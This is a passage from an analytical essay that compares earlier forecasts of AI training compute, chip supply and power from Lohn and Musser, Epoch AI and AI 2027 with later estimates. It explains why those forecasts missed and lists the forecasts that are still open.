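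Lohn and Musser's estimate of 28 million chips was probably about ten times too high. Nvidia reportedly shipped 2.64 million data-centre chips in 2022, according to a later study by Epoch AI. Lohn and Musser recognised that they were overcounting, because data-centre chips cost more than gaming chips and so make up a smaller share of units than of revenue. They also pointed out that the error mattered little. When demand doubles every 3.4 months, having a tenth as many chips brings the limit forward by only 11 months.

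Their third reason was that chips sharing the work of a large run must constantly exchange results, which causes congestion. The largest recent language model had used 4,480 chips, and some experts doubted that developers could go much further with models like GPT-3. But Meta used 16,384 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B two years later, and xAI probably used well over 100,000 for Grok 4.

Lohn and Musser were right that training compute couldn't keep growing 10× a year. Most of the slowdown they described had happened before they wrote, and GPT-3's training compute was already 5.5 times smaller than their version of the trend predicted. They also expected AI progress to depend much less on ever larger runs, and advised governments to favour training researchers over buying computing power. But from GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute still grew about 1,600-fold in five years, or 4.2× a year.

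Their figures for individual models were more accurate. They calculated that GPT-4 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, and Epoch AI's estimate for the actual model is equivalent to about 230,000. The agreement is partly luck, because they had assumed that GPT-4 would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3.

### Feasible runs in 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year for the rest of the decade. It estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data a developer could obtain for one run, and converted each amount into FLOP. It also considered latency, the unavoidable delay as data moves through a model's layers and between chips. Because many training steps must run in sequence, these delays limit how much training fits into a few months.

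| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI considered the limits together and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used and almost exactly what growth of 4× a year would produce. Power would be the first obstacle, followed by chips.

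The power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose chips needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

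To estimate how much power a developer could get, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It then assumed that one company would have a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to a single run:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

The chip estimate also used the 26% share (0.33 × 0.80). The 33% is based on Google, which held perhaps 0.4 to 1.4 million of the world's 1.5 to 3.5 million H100e at the start of 2024. For the 80%, Epoch AI assumed that serving last year's model takes about as much compute as was used to train it. If training compute grows 4× a year, the new model then gets 80% of the total.

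Nobody can check the 2030 result yet, but some of the assumptions already look wrong. The 26% share is too high for current developers. If OpenAI, the largest user, had put all its research chips into one training run at the end of 2025, that run would have used only 5.6% of the world's operating compute.

The supply estimates, however, look too low. Epoch AI's central estimate was that one run could use 100 million H100e. If this was 26% of the world's total, that total would be about 385 million. Sales are on course to exceed that. Even if spending on chips followed UBS's forecast through 2028 and then stopped growing, the total would reach roughly 600 million by the end of 2030. A 5.6% share of that would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, still above the headline figure.

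Power for AI has also grown faster than expected. The chips sold by mid-2026 and installed in the United States would need about 26 GW if they were all running and as efficient as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate allowed 30 GW for 2030. Epoch AI chose cautious utility forecasts because it wasn't clear how quickly companies could build power plants and transmission lines.

The forecast also now requires less growth than it did in 2024. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training compute has to grow only 3× a year from July 2025 to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

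### Estimates and forecasts from early 2025

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3× a year since 2019. Training compute was growing 4× to 5× a year. Dividing these rates suggests that the largest training run's share of the world's chips was rising 1.7× to 2.2× a year. At that pace, a share of 2.7% would reach 20% in 2.6 to 3.6 years.

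The 2.3× figure is an average, and growth varied widely from year to year. In Epoch AI's series, the stock grew about 1.7× in 2023 and 2.7× in 2024. To estimate the mix of chip models, Epoch AI used a dataset of large computing sites that covered only about 20% of spending, then scaled the result up to match Nvidia's revenue. It left out Google's TPUs, which it thought might provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips.

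The gap turned out to be much less urgent than these raw figures suggest. The world's total AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. After accounting for longer training runs, even 5× growth in training compute that year required a single run's share of the total to grow by only about a fifth.

AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, is easy to check because it gave totals for each year. It predicted that memory and advanced packaging would limit chip production. Capacity for both could double each year, but newer chips would be harder to make, so production would grow only 1.65× a year. Chips would also become 1.35× more efficient each year, so total compute would grow about 2.2× a year.

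| End of year | Forecast total (H100e) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million sold |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million sold, at the current pace |
| 2027 | 100 million | |

AI 2027's forecast for 2025 looks excellent because two errors partly cancelled out. Its starting total was probably too high, and it predicted growth of 2.1× that year, but actual growth was close to 3×. Its total for 2026 is about 20% too low because the predicted growth is too slow and no similar error in the starting point offsets it.

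Companies spent much more than AI 2027 predicted. It forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, while UBS later put AI capital spending at about $1 trillion, though the two categories may not match exactly. Capacity didn't exceed the forecast by as much, so each dollar seems to have bought less computing than forecast.

AI 2027's forecast for the leading company was quite accurate. It expected the company to average 1 million H100e during 2025, and OpenAI averaged about 0.9 million, assuming its capacity grew steadily through the year. AI 2027 also predicted that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would finish in May 2025. Grok 4, released two months later, used about half that, and its share of the world's compute was close to the predicted 2.4%.

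AI 2027 predicted that the share would rise to about 5% for later runs and then fall below 4% in 2027, as AI systems took over research and needed more chips for experiments. In that scenario, training runs' share of the total falls even though developers could make the runs larger.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

The most common mistake was to treat supply or budgets as nearly fixed. Carey assumed that companies could spend no more than their 2018 research budgets, and Lohn and Musser assumed a constant flow of chips. But when demand rose after the release of ChatGPT, companies spent far more and chip makers expanded. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $115.3 billion two years later. Some of that increase came from higher prices, so the supply of chips grew less than revenue. Supply also takes time to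 respond, so a limit can hold for a year or two even if it later rises.

Forecasters also extrapolated from unusual models or years. AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other models of its time, most of it to simulate games. Extending the 3.4-month doubling time from AlphaGo Zero gives about a million petaflop/s-days by the time of GPT-3. Lohn and Musser's fitted line gives 20,000, and GPT-3 actually used 3,640. Similarly, new capacity from chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 2.5× a year after that. Someone who expected the 2023 pace to continue for two more years would have overestimated sales by a factor of almost six.

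Some calculations also combine quantities that aren't comparable. Epoch AI's 26% share treated all of Google's chips as available to one AI developer, but Epoch AI later estimated that DeepMind uses slightly under half of them. Dividing training growth by the 2.3× figure is misleading because training compute also grows when runs get longer, while the 2.3× figure covers only the capacity of Nvidia's chips.

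A long gap between large models can look like the end of a trend. About 20 months after GPT-3, Lohn and Musser noted that GPT-4 had been "slow to arrive" and suggested that OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products such as Codex, which writes code. GPT-4 came out 14 months later, and its training compute was roughly in line with growth of 4× to 5× a year since GPT-3. The lack of published estimates for 2026 could also be misread as the end of the trend, although this time there may have been large training runs that nobody outside the companies could measure.

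### Forecasts that are still open

| Forecast | When the result will be known | Situation in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 | early 2027 | about 45 million sold |
| 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 | early 2028 | would take growth of about 2× in 2027 |
| A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027 | when estimates for 2026 and 2027 appear | largest published estimate is 5 × 10²⁶ |
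| A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 | end of 2030 | would take growth of 3× a year after Grok 4 |

The run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP looks the least likely, because it would require training compute to grow about 9× a year after Grok 4, nearly twice the long-term rate. It may never be clear whether the forecast for 2030 was right, because Epoch AI predicted what developers could do, not what they would choose to do. If nobody trains a model as large as the forecast, developers might have lacked the power or chips, or they might have found a better use for them.
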